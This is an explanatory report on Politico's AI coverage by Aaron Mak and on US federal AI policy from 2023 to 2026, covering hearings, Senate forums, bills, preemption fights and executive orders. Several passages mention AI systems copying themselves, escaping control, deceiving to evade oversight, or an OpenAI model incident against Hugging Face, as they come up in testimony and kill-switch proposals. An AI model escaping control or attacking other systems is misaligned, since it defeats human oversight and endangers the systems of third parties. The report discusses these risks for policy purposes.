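# Aaron Mak, Politico's Morning Tech and federal AI policy, 2023 to 2026

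## Aaron Mak, Morning Tech and what can be attributed to him

Aaron Mak is a reporter at Politico, a news organisation that covers politics and policy in Washington, and he writes about how government deals with artificial intelligence (AI). Politico also publishes Morning Tech, a technology policy newsletter produced by a team of reporters. The team had a lot of AI news to cover between 2023 and 2026. Senators met technology executives privately, committees held hearings, two presidents issued conflicting orders, and state legislatures passed their own AI laws while Congress argued over whether to override them.

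Little of the coverage can be attributed to Mak so far. One article carries his byline on the website of the organisation it describes, and a second, about lawsuits against chatbot makers, is probably his. The earlier of the two seems to date from December 2025. No byline found so far shows that he worked on Morning Tech in 2023, so it is unconfirmed whether he wrote the newsletter that year. This account does not draw on Politico's own page about Mak, which presumably lists far more of his articles.

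### Hearings, bills, frameworks and orders

Reporting on federal AI policy uses a few procedural terms, and how much a piece of news matters depends on which term applies.

In a congressional hearing, a committee questions witnesses, usually in public. The hearing puts statements on the record but does not change the law. In 2023, for example, the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Mądry told a House subcommittee that "very few players will be able to compete" in building generative AI because the work requires rare skills and enormous capital, MIT News reported.

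Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the text of the "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026, when the bill was at the very start of the legislative process. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. The companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out such an order.

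A legislative framework is a published outline of what a law should contain. It is less detailed than a bill and has no legal force. The White House issued one in March 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the framework urged Congress to rely on existing laws, limit new agencies and regulations, and leave some of the hardest legal questions to the courts.

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. It binds them at once, within the powers the Constitution and existing statutes give the president, and a later president can revoke it.

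Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state rules by statute, but a president acting alone has much less power to do so. A few days after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, addressed whether the administration could really block the states. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, answered "Certainly not through an executive order alone". Butler is an advocate on one side of the dispute, but the distinction he draws between an order and a statute is ordinary constitutional law. Congress had already rejected one attempt at preemption, a moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate voted 99–1 to strip from a budget bill, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* recounts.

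### Who writes Politico's AI coverage

This report attributes an article to Mak only when the byline names him. Several reporters may contribute items to one edition of a newsletter, an editor may rework them, and people who quote the edition later often credit "Politico" or the newsletter. A byline identifies the reporter responsible for a piece, but editors commonly write the headline, so the headline of an article attributed to Mak may not be his.

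Other organisations' press pages show that Politico has spread the work among several reporters. MIT News credits the newsletter item about Mądry's testimony to Mohar Chatterjee, then a fellow at Politico. Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalism, later reported that Politico had hired Chatterjee to cover technology and AI after a year in the fellowship. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites a third reporter, Anthony Adragna, for Politico's account of Senator Ted Cruz's moratorium plan. *Steve Heuser*, a speaker biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre in Colorado, describes Heuser as Politico's Global Technology Editor and the head of a team covering tech policy in the United States and Europe.

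The Chatterjee item, a Politico newsletter item about AI in Congress, bears most directly on 2023, and it is credited to someone other than Mak. He may still have contributed to other editions of the newsletter, but his later coverage of AI is not enough to attribute a 2023 Politico newsletter item on the subject to him.

### "A rulebook for the AI in your glasses"

The one article that carries Mak's name, *A rulebook for the AI in your glasses*, survives as an excerpt on the website of NewDEAL, a network of state and local officials. The article covers the NewDEAL Forum's newly released report, "The Future of Government with AI". Mak describes the Forum as a nonprofit whose members include state officials, and the report as an AI roadmap for states.

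Three politicians led the task force behind it: Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly; Dorcey Applyrs, the mayor-elect of Albany, New York; and Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, California. As Mak relays them, their recommendations are about how governments can use AI themselves. Local governments could use it to speed up permits, ease traffic congestion and improve wildfire prevention. The excerpt ends with the report's call for governments to take an active part in AI and not to "focus solely on regulation".

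Mak presents the report as a "rebuke" to Trump's executive order against state AI regulation, but the order and the recommendations he lists deal with different things. The order targeted rules that states impose on AI companies. A city that uses AI to process building permits imposes no rule on anyone, and an administration that wants AI to spread quickly would have little reason to object. The line Mak quotes even warns governments against thinking only about regulation. The report could still be a rebuke in a broader sense, since telling states to be active on AI assumes that they have a role of their own, and the task force may argue this openly in the full document. But the excerpt quotes no passage in which the task force mentions the order. On this evidence, the contrast with Trump comes from Mak or his editor, and readers should check the full report before attributing it to the task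 force.

The headline is also odd, because nothing in the excerpt concerns glasses. The NewDEAL item was probably one entry in a longer newsletter, and the headline belonged to the main item above it. That newsletter may not have been Morning Tech. Mak writes that NewDEAL shared the report exclusively with "POLITICO's Morning Tech team", which is how a writer for a sister newsletter might refer to colleagues, though it could equally be house style within Morning Tech. The article therefore connects Mak to the team's work but doesn't establish whether he was a regular author of Morning Tech, even at the time he wrote the article.

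### Dating the article

NewDEAL's page gives the date as 28 October 2026, which cannot be right because a copy of the page was saved by 27 July 2026. Rebuilding a website sometimes gives old posts a new date, which may have happened here.

The text itself gives a much better estimate, the second half of December 2025. Applyrs won Albany's mayoral election in November 2025 and took office in January 2026, so "mayor-elect" fits only the weeks in between. Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, the date of Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). A slightly earlier date is conceivable, since the order was public knowledge before Trump signed it, but Mak refers to it as already existing.

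The ten months between the two dates change how the article reads. In December 2025 the order was days old, and any new document about states and AI would naturally have been compared with it. Unless the task force wrote very fast, it must have done most of its work before the signing, which is another reason for caution about "rebuke". The date also establishes what the task force's leaders were doing at the time, which matters most for Bores.

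### What the exclusive was worth, and to whom

In an exclusive, a source gives one news outlet its material before anyone else has it. The outlet gets a story that its competitors lack, and often time to read the document before publication. Such stories are much of what a newsletter offers subscribers who want news early. The source is almost certain to get coverage that reaches the readers it most wants. A think tank that offers a report to one reporter has a fair chance of getting a paragraph or two, even when sending it to fifty at once might have interested none of them.

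The source also chooses the timing. The reporter on Politico's kill switch bill story had the same kind of access, working from legislative text "viewed first by POLITICO". The story came out on the day the sponsors planned to introduce the bill, days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving its own models. Coverage that week was more useful to the sponsors than it would have been a month earlier. Neither the access nor the timing makes Politico's description of the bill less accurate.

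Exclusives tend to lack outside comment, because people who have not seen a document cannot criticise it and a reporter who shows it to them may lose the exclusive. In the NewDEAL excerpt, every recommendation and quotation comes from the report. A short newsletter item has little room for outside comment, though the complete version may have included some. Readers need another source to judge whether the advice on permits or wildfires is good.

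It also helps to know who is speaking. Calling the NewDEAL Forum a "nonprofit" is accurate but leaves out its politics. NewDEAL invites visitors to its website to read "the ideas shaping how Democrats govern". Criticism of a Republican president's order is less surprising from a Democratic network than from a neutral association of state officials.

The excerpt identifies Bores only as an assemblymember, but by December 2025 he was also running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, and AI policy was central to the race. He had led the RAISE Act, a New York bill that would require transparency from AI developers, and Leading the Future, a super PAC with AI industry backing, was campaigning against him. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Yildirim (2026) reported in *The New York Democratic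 Primaries Are Also a Battleground for the AI Industry* that outside groups had spent more than $40 million on the contest by the day of the Democratic primary in June 2026. More than $26 million of that went on advertisements, the second-highest advertising total for a House primary in recent history. A Politico item that showed Bores defying Trump and promoting useful AI in the same paragraph was good publicity for his campaign.

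Bores also had a financial interest. He used to work at Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to government agencies among others, and has said that he left over its contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. In early 2026 Veronica Irwin, writing for the AI publication Transformer, noted a Politico report that he had kept Palantir stock until January of that year, three months into his campaign. If the dating above is correct, he still held it when the NewDEAL report came out, so he was co-leading a task force that advised governments to adopt AI while he owned shares in a company that sells it to them. Nothing suggests that the shares influenced the recommendations, and the sum may have been trivial, but a reader of the report would still want to know about them. Politico, which had received the exclusive, later reported the shareholding.

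### A probable second article

The other piece that can be linked to Mak is a Politico story about lawsuits that treat chatbots as "dangerous products". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists the story among its press mentions because it quoted Michelle Lopes Maldonado, ITIF's associate director of AI policy. ITIF's entry, *The Lawsuits That Could Give AI Its 'Big Tobacco' Moment* (2026), is dated 6 June 2026 and doesn't name the reporter. Mak's name comes from Feedbagel, a website that posts machine-written summaries of articles. Feedbagel's *AI companies face growing wave of product liability lawsuits amid federal regulatory vacuum* carries the line "By Aaron Mak" and covers the same subject, including the comparison with tobacco, so it very probably summarises the Politico story. An automated summary is weak evidence of authorship, though,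 because it can omit a co-author or give the wrong name. Politico's own byline would confirm who wrote it.

The story is about what happens when Congress does not act. Product liability law lets people harmed by a product sue its maker over a defective design or a missing warning. Courts have applied these rules to cars and medicines for decades, so plaintiffs do not need a new AI statute. The tobacco comparison refers to the 1990s litigation, which ended with the largest American cigarette companies agreeing to pay the states more than $200 billion. Feedbagel's summary ties the chatbot suits to the lack of federal safety regulation and frustration over it, and mentions a New Mexico jury that held Meta liable for failing to protect users from sexual predators. That verdict is an imperfect precedent because the case was about Meta's social networks, and a chatbot maker would defend itself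 on different facts.

Product liability is mostly state law, so federal preemption could also affect the suits. A federal statute that displaced only laws written specifically for AI would probably let them continue, while a broader one could end many of them. The summary presents the frustration with Congress as a finding of the article, so it isn't evidence of Mak's own opinion.

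## Congress: forums, hearings, frameworks and bills

Congress often discussed AI between 2023 and 2026 but passed very little legislation on it. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, listed one enacted law as of its August update, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after notice. It does not regulate how companies build or release AI models.

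Most of the other activity consisted of hearings, forums, frameworks and unfinished bills. Anyone could watch the 2023 hearings and can still read the transcripts, but the Senate held its AI Insight Forums behind closed doors. Frameworks and bills are both public, but only a bill can become law. The House and Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

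### The 2023 hearings

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law by playing a clone of his own voice. Software had made the clone from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then swore in three witnesses: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI systems.

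*Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, records Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asking each witness for two or three rules they would impose as "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke their licences. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape "into the wild", and independent auditors would check compliance. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted an agency that could recall products already on the market, and more funding for research on trustworthy AI.

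Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM calls "precision regulation". Companies would assess the impact of high-risk uses, test them for bias and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether a new agency should regulate the technology, she answered "I don't think so", and later explained that existing regulators had authority in their own fields. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, which weakened her case for relying on them.

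The session of 25 July dealt with more severe risks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified about a six-month study with biosecurity experts. He said AI tools could already supply some of the specialised knowledge needed to make biological weapons, though "incompletely and unreliably", and he saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it within two to three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to stored models, and to require new models to pass safety tests by outside and government experts before release. He also wanted funding for research into testing, because developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviours before releasing it widely.

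Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, called for licences, liability rules and independent audits. He wanted much more safety research too, including work on defences against AI systems that escape control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported licensing and a national agency. According to the transcript of the July session, which has the same main title, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then added demands of his own:

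- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine;
- a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people;
- a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself;
- compulsory recall of systems that break the rules.

Five of the six witnesses, all except Montgomery, wanted some outside check on powerful models before release. Their agreement is limited evidence of a wider consensus, because committee leaders have a large say in who testifies and Blumenthal, who chaired both sessions, said in July that he had come to favour a new regulatory agency. He called the July hearing a step towards "real laws, enforceable laws". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was less hopeful. He said that in his time in the Senate there had been plenty of talk about Big Tech and "absolutely zero movement" on meaningful legislation.

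### The AI Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

Majority Leader Chuck Schumer argued that hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, would not work for a subject as complex as AI. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", VentureBeat reported. He and Senators Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich convened nine AI Insight Forums in the autumn of 2023.

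Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Google's Sundar Pichai were among the almost two dozen guests at the first forum on 13 September. Civil rights and labour leaders also came, along with one academic, the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji. All 100 senators were invited, but the event was closed to the public (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Schumer said more than 60 senators came (The Washington Times, 2023). Each guest had three minutes to speak before Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. Under the schedule that Axios (2023) obtained, senators outside Schumer's group could not make remarks or question the speakers.

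Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and said the executives should testify in public. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that senators sat there and asked no questions. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, estimated the combined net worth of the people in the room at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*). Later forums' guest lists drew similar complaints. For the ninth, on national security, Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* listed two civil society groups and one labour union among 21 attendees.

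Schumer told reporters that future forums could be open, according to Axios (2023), but he also defended the private format. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he praised the first group as diverse and said its members had talked to each other "unvarnished". This is a reasonable argument for privacy, since executives tend to recite prepared positions when they expect to be broadcast. The reason for requiring the senators in the room to stay silent is less clear.

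The closed doors also limited what outsiders could learn. Montgomery's opposition to a new agency is in a sworn transcript, along with Graham's incredulous follow-up questions. When IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licensing at the first forum, the public found out because someone in the room told the Associated Press anonymously. The most quoted result of the day came from Schumer, who said that when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, "every single person raised their hands". The question was too broad to settle much, since Microsoft, which favoured licences, and IBM, which opposed them, could both say yes.

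In May 2024 the four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, released a roadmap titled *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It included a list of attendees with links to their written statements. The senators wrote that more than 150 experts had taken part. Another reason they gave for working outside the committees was that AI does not fall neatly under any one of them.

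The roadmap's best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible, with emergency funding to close the gap. Roll Call (2024) explained that the figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, not the forums. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led the commission, which finished its work in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Schmidt was also a guest at the first forum.

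Other recommendations included money for AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a shared computing resource for researchers, and legislation on retraining workers. The senators were cautious about regulation, asking committees to look for gaps in existing law and, where necessary, to write "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses". This was closer to what Montgomery had requested than to the licensing Altman had proposed. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document. The working group could not appropriate money itself, and it left the writing of bills to the committees.

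### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley had published a much stricter plan in early September 2023, a few days before the first forum. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the plan's five pillars as licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

The licensing proposal would require companies developing sophisticated AI models, or models for high-risk situations, to register with the oversight body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body could audit companies that applied for licences and would cooperate with other enforcement agencies.

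Under the liability proposals, people could sue AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Congress would also make clear that AI companies cannot rely on Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The two senators had already introduced a separate bill on Section 230 that summer. The transparency proposals would require developers to disclose information about training data, accuracy and known limitations, and would give users a right to know that they were dealing with AI. Export controls and sanctions would keep advanced AI from hostile countries.

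Most of the objections concerned the licence. At the May hearing Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover "the vastness of this game-changing tool". Altman answered that he had future systems in mind and that current models did not need a licensing agency. That would narrow the task, but a regulator would still have to decide when a model was capable enough to need a licence, and Amodei told the same subcommittee in July that the science of testing was "in its infancy". Hirono also raised a problem with IBM's alternative of regulating uses. The same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it has no single use to regulate.

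Another objection is that licences protect large companies from competition. OpenAI asked for licensing and Microsoft endorsed it. Mądry had already warned that few companies could afford to build generative AI, and a licence would add legal and auditing costs. Exempting models below a capability threshold would help small developers only until they had nearly caught up with the large companies. Hawley had accused the forum's guests of giving Congress "tips on how to help them make more money", yet his own framework included licensing, which two of the biggest AI companies wanted. Their support doesn't make licensing bad policy, since a company can favour a rule both because it is sensible and because it keeps rivals out.

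Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of 2023, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still describes the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as not enacted.

### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 the main argument over AI in Congress was whether states should be able to regulate it. In May, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to that year's budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category is broad and can include software that screens job applicants or sets insurance prices. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214.

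Because the moratorium was in a budget bill, the Senate could pass it through a procedure called reconciliation, which requires a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. But each provision in a reconciliation bill must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. States that took the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

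Several Republicans still objected. In late June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for child safety and artists' likenesses. She soon withdrew her support, saying the exceptions were too weak. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, and the budget bill became law without it three days later.

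The 99 senators who voted that night to remove the moratorium did not necessarily all oppose preemption. The moratorium was going to lose once the compromise had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Supporters soon tried again.

Their main argument was that fifty different sets of state rules would be too costly for AI companies to follow. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) helps test this claim by comparing the three leading state bills on frontier models as they stood in July 2025. All three would have made large developers publish their safety plans. California's SB-53 would have required reports of serious incidents within fifteen days, and New York's RAISE Act within 72 hours. Michigan's bill had no incident reporting but called for an annual outside audit. Only New York's bill would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable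 risk of causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A company could handle most of these differences by meeting the strictest version everywhere, which would mean reporting within 72 hours and commissioning one audit. New York's deployment rule is harder to handle this way, because a company that withheld a model there might have to withhold it nationally, and New York legislators would be making a decision for people who can't vote them out. This is a better argument for preemption than the cost of paperwork. The differences could also grow if many more states legislated without coordinating.

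Opponents replied that the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Congress had spent two years on hearings and forums without passing a general AI law, so they had little reason to expect one soon. Ten years is also a long time in AI; the moratorium would have lasted until 2035, and ChatGPT was less than three years old when the Senate voted. Trump's executive order of December 2025, which Mak's article mentions, targeted state AI laws without waiting for Congress.

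### The proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to answer the objection that preemption left nothing in place of state rules. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years and written existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

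On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill that draws on a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Its requirements increase with the developer's size. According to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), they include published descriptions of models, risk management plans, independent audits, reports of serious incidents and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The audits resemble what Altman and Bengio requested in 2023, but the summary lists no licence requirement. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

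In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted new language on containing AI systems, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

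By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, had partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act, but many Democrats considered its preemption provisions unacceptable. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Democratic leaders also resented Trahan for bypassing them. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for "constant oversight" of frontier models that did not address preemption. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, responded that there would be no compromise unless she got "serious about preemption". Both parties had by then proposed federal oversight of frontier models, but the main obstacle to a deal was still whether federal law would preempt state laws.

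The kill switch attracted support more quickly. *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, linked the idea to what it called OpenAI's cyberattack against Hugging Face. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, federal officials would decide when to shut a model down. The switch Russell proposed in 2023 would have to operate whenever a system broke into other computers, even if no official had noticed. Guthrie said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, previewed a bill with an "emergency switch" and a federal agency to set standards.

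California's experience suggests that shutdown requirements are hard to apply to open-source models. SB-1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Phillips-Robins and Singer recount that critics worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers. A company that can turn off a model on its own servers still can't turn off copies that other people have downloaded.

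Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw AI that exceeds human abilities and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The article's headline, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, raises a problem of definition that licensing also faced. Too broad a list of traits would ban products already on sale, while developers could work around one that was too narrow. Casar has since named a more limited ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

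The Sanders–Casar ban had not become law by early December 2026, when Sanders again urged a ban in a Senate speech. The last clear account of the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch proposals dates from 9 October, when Hashim predicted that none of the bills then under discussion would pass that year. The Library of Congress's bill records would show any committee action since. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

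## Presidential action: from Biden's order to Trump's

While Congress argued, Presidents Biden and Trump made much of federal AI policy. A president can direct agencies, decide what the government buys and ask companies to cooperate. He can compel a private company only if a law allows it, but several older laws are broad enough to cover AI. Biden relied mainly on a law that Congress passed during the Korean War, and Trump's Commerce Department probably relied on an export law.

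### Biden's Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned work to agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes it as applying mainly to government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity.

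In one section, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to put duties on companies. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

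A company may not know what a model can do before training it, so the order also set a provisional threshold based on computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of that size would need about twelve days to reach the main threshold, and longer in practice because no cluster runs constantly at full capacity.

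Counting the operations used to train a model is easier than measuring how dangerous it is, but the count is only a rough guide to the danger. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

The reports had to cover training plans, red-team results and security, including how the company protected the model's weights. Anyone who stole these numbers could use them to run the model. This part of the order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, even after reporting an alarming test result.

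Critics still thought Biden had stretched the act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply and production crises and that Biden lacked authority for some of his order's provisions. The objection is weaker against reporting requirements than it would have been against licensing requirements, because the act also lets the government collect information from industry. Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question.

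Biden used a different power for cloud computing. Under emergency economic legislation, he had the Commerce Department propose rules that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models.

### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's instructions to agencies, including one to collect reports from AI companies, lapsed immediately.

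The work agencies had already finished remained, and any company could still follow NIST's published guidance. On 23 January Trump signed a second order, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also commissioned a national AI plan.

Arrangements that did not depend on Biden's order could continue. NIST had made voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not include other frontier companies or require the results to be made public. NIST's testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still examining Anthropic's models in 2026.

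Revoking the 2023 order also did not affect regulations issued under other statutes, such as Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which restricted exports of advanced AI technology under export law. Commerce did not announce that it would rescind that rule until May 2025, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* summarises it as a programme to remove regulations, build infrastructure and support open-source AI, but also lists model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity. The plan therefore kept some of Biden's concerns but dropped the reporting duty he had imposed. It also proposed considering a state's "AI climate" when distributing federal money, an idea that returned in December.

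Trump signed three orders alongside the plan. They promoted exports of American AI, sped up permits for data centres and told agencies not to buy what the administration called "woke AI". All three dealt with areas the federal government already controlled. The purchasing order, for example, affected what a company could sell to agencies but not to private customers.

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

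Trump had less direct control over the states. His order of 11 December 2025 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state AI laws it considered onerous, and set consequences for states whose laws were listed. It also directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, as the technology news site MeriTalk reported.

States on the list could lose leftover money from a federal broadband programme, much as they would have under Senator Cruz's moratorium. Agencies also had to look for other discretionary grants they could attach conditions to. The White House's terms allowed a state that already had such a law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant.

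The order, as printed in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025), also directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It directed the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when state laws requiring AI models to alter truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

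None of these steps overrides a state law by itself, because the Constitution makes federal statutes, but not a president's policies, supreme over state law. An agency's rules can preempt state law only if Congress has given the agency power to make them. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The FCC would need to show that its powers over communications networks extend to AI models, which is doubtful. Agencies can add conditions to grants only where Congress allows it.

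The funding threat could still work without a court ruling. A state that depends on a grant might decide that an AI law is not worth a long lawsuit, especially if the law is new and has helped few people so far.

Trump argued that some states violate the Constitution by regulating beyond their borders and so interfering with interstate commerce. The argument has some force because developers usually sell the same model nationwide. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that set housing standards for pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though most of the affected farmers were elsewhere. A state law is therefore not invalid just because it imposes costs on out-of-state companies.

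The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), also claimed that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to "produce false results". Whether that would happen depends on the product. Software that estimates a borrower's chance of defaulting could become less accurate if its maker adjusted the scores to equalise results between groups. A ranking of job applicants is partly a judgement about what the employer values, so changing it wouldn't necessarily make it false.

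Opponents could also point out that the Senate had rejected the moratorium only five months earlier. Courts have tended to view presidential power as weakest when a president acts against the will of Congress. The vote does not settle the question, though, because Congress declined to block state laws without forbidding the Justice Department to challenge them.

The White House seems to have understood that it needed legislation. The order directed advisers to work with Congress on a national law that would preempt state rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An earlier draft had met opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, and the final version limited what the law should preempt. Its exemptions included child safety and states' own purchase and use of AI, the subject of the NewDEAL report that Mak covered.

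### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. People could use it to repair hospital or banking systems or to break into them. Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to a commentary in Just Security.

The White House prepared an order in May and invited technology executives to the signing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Trump called off the signing after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want to put a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

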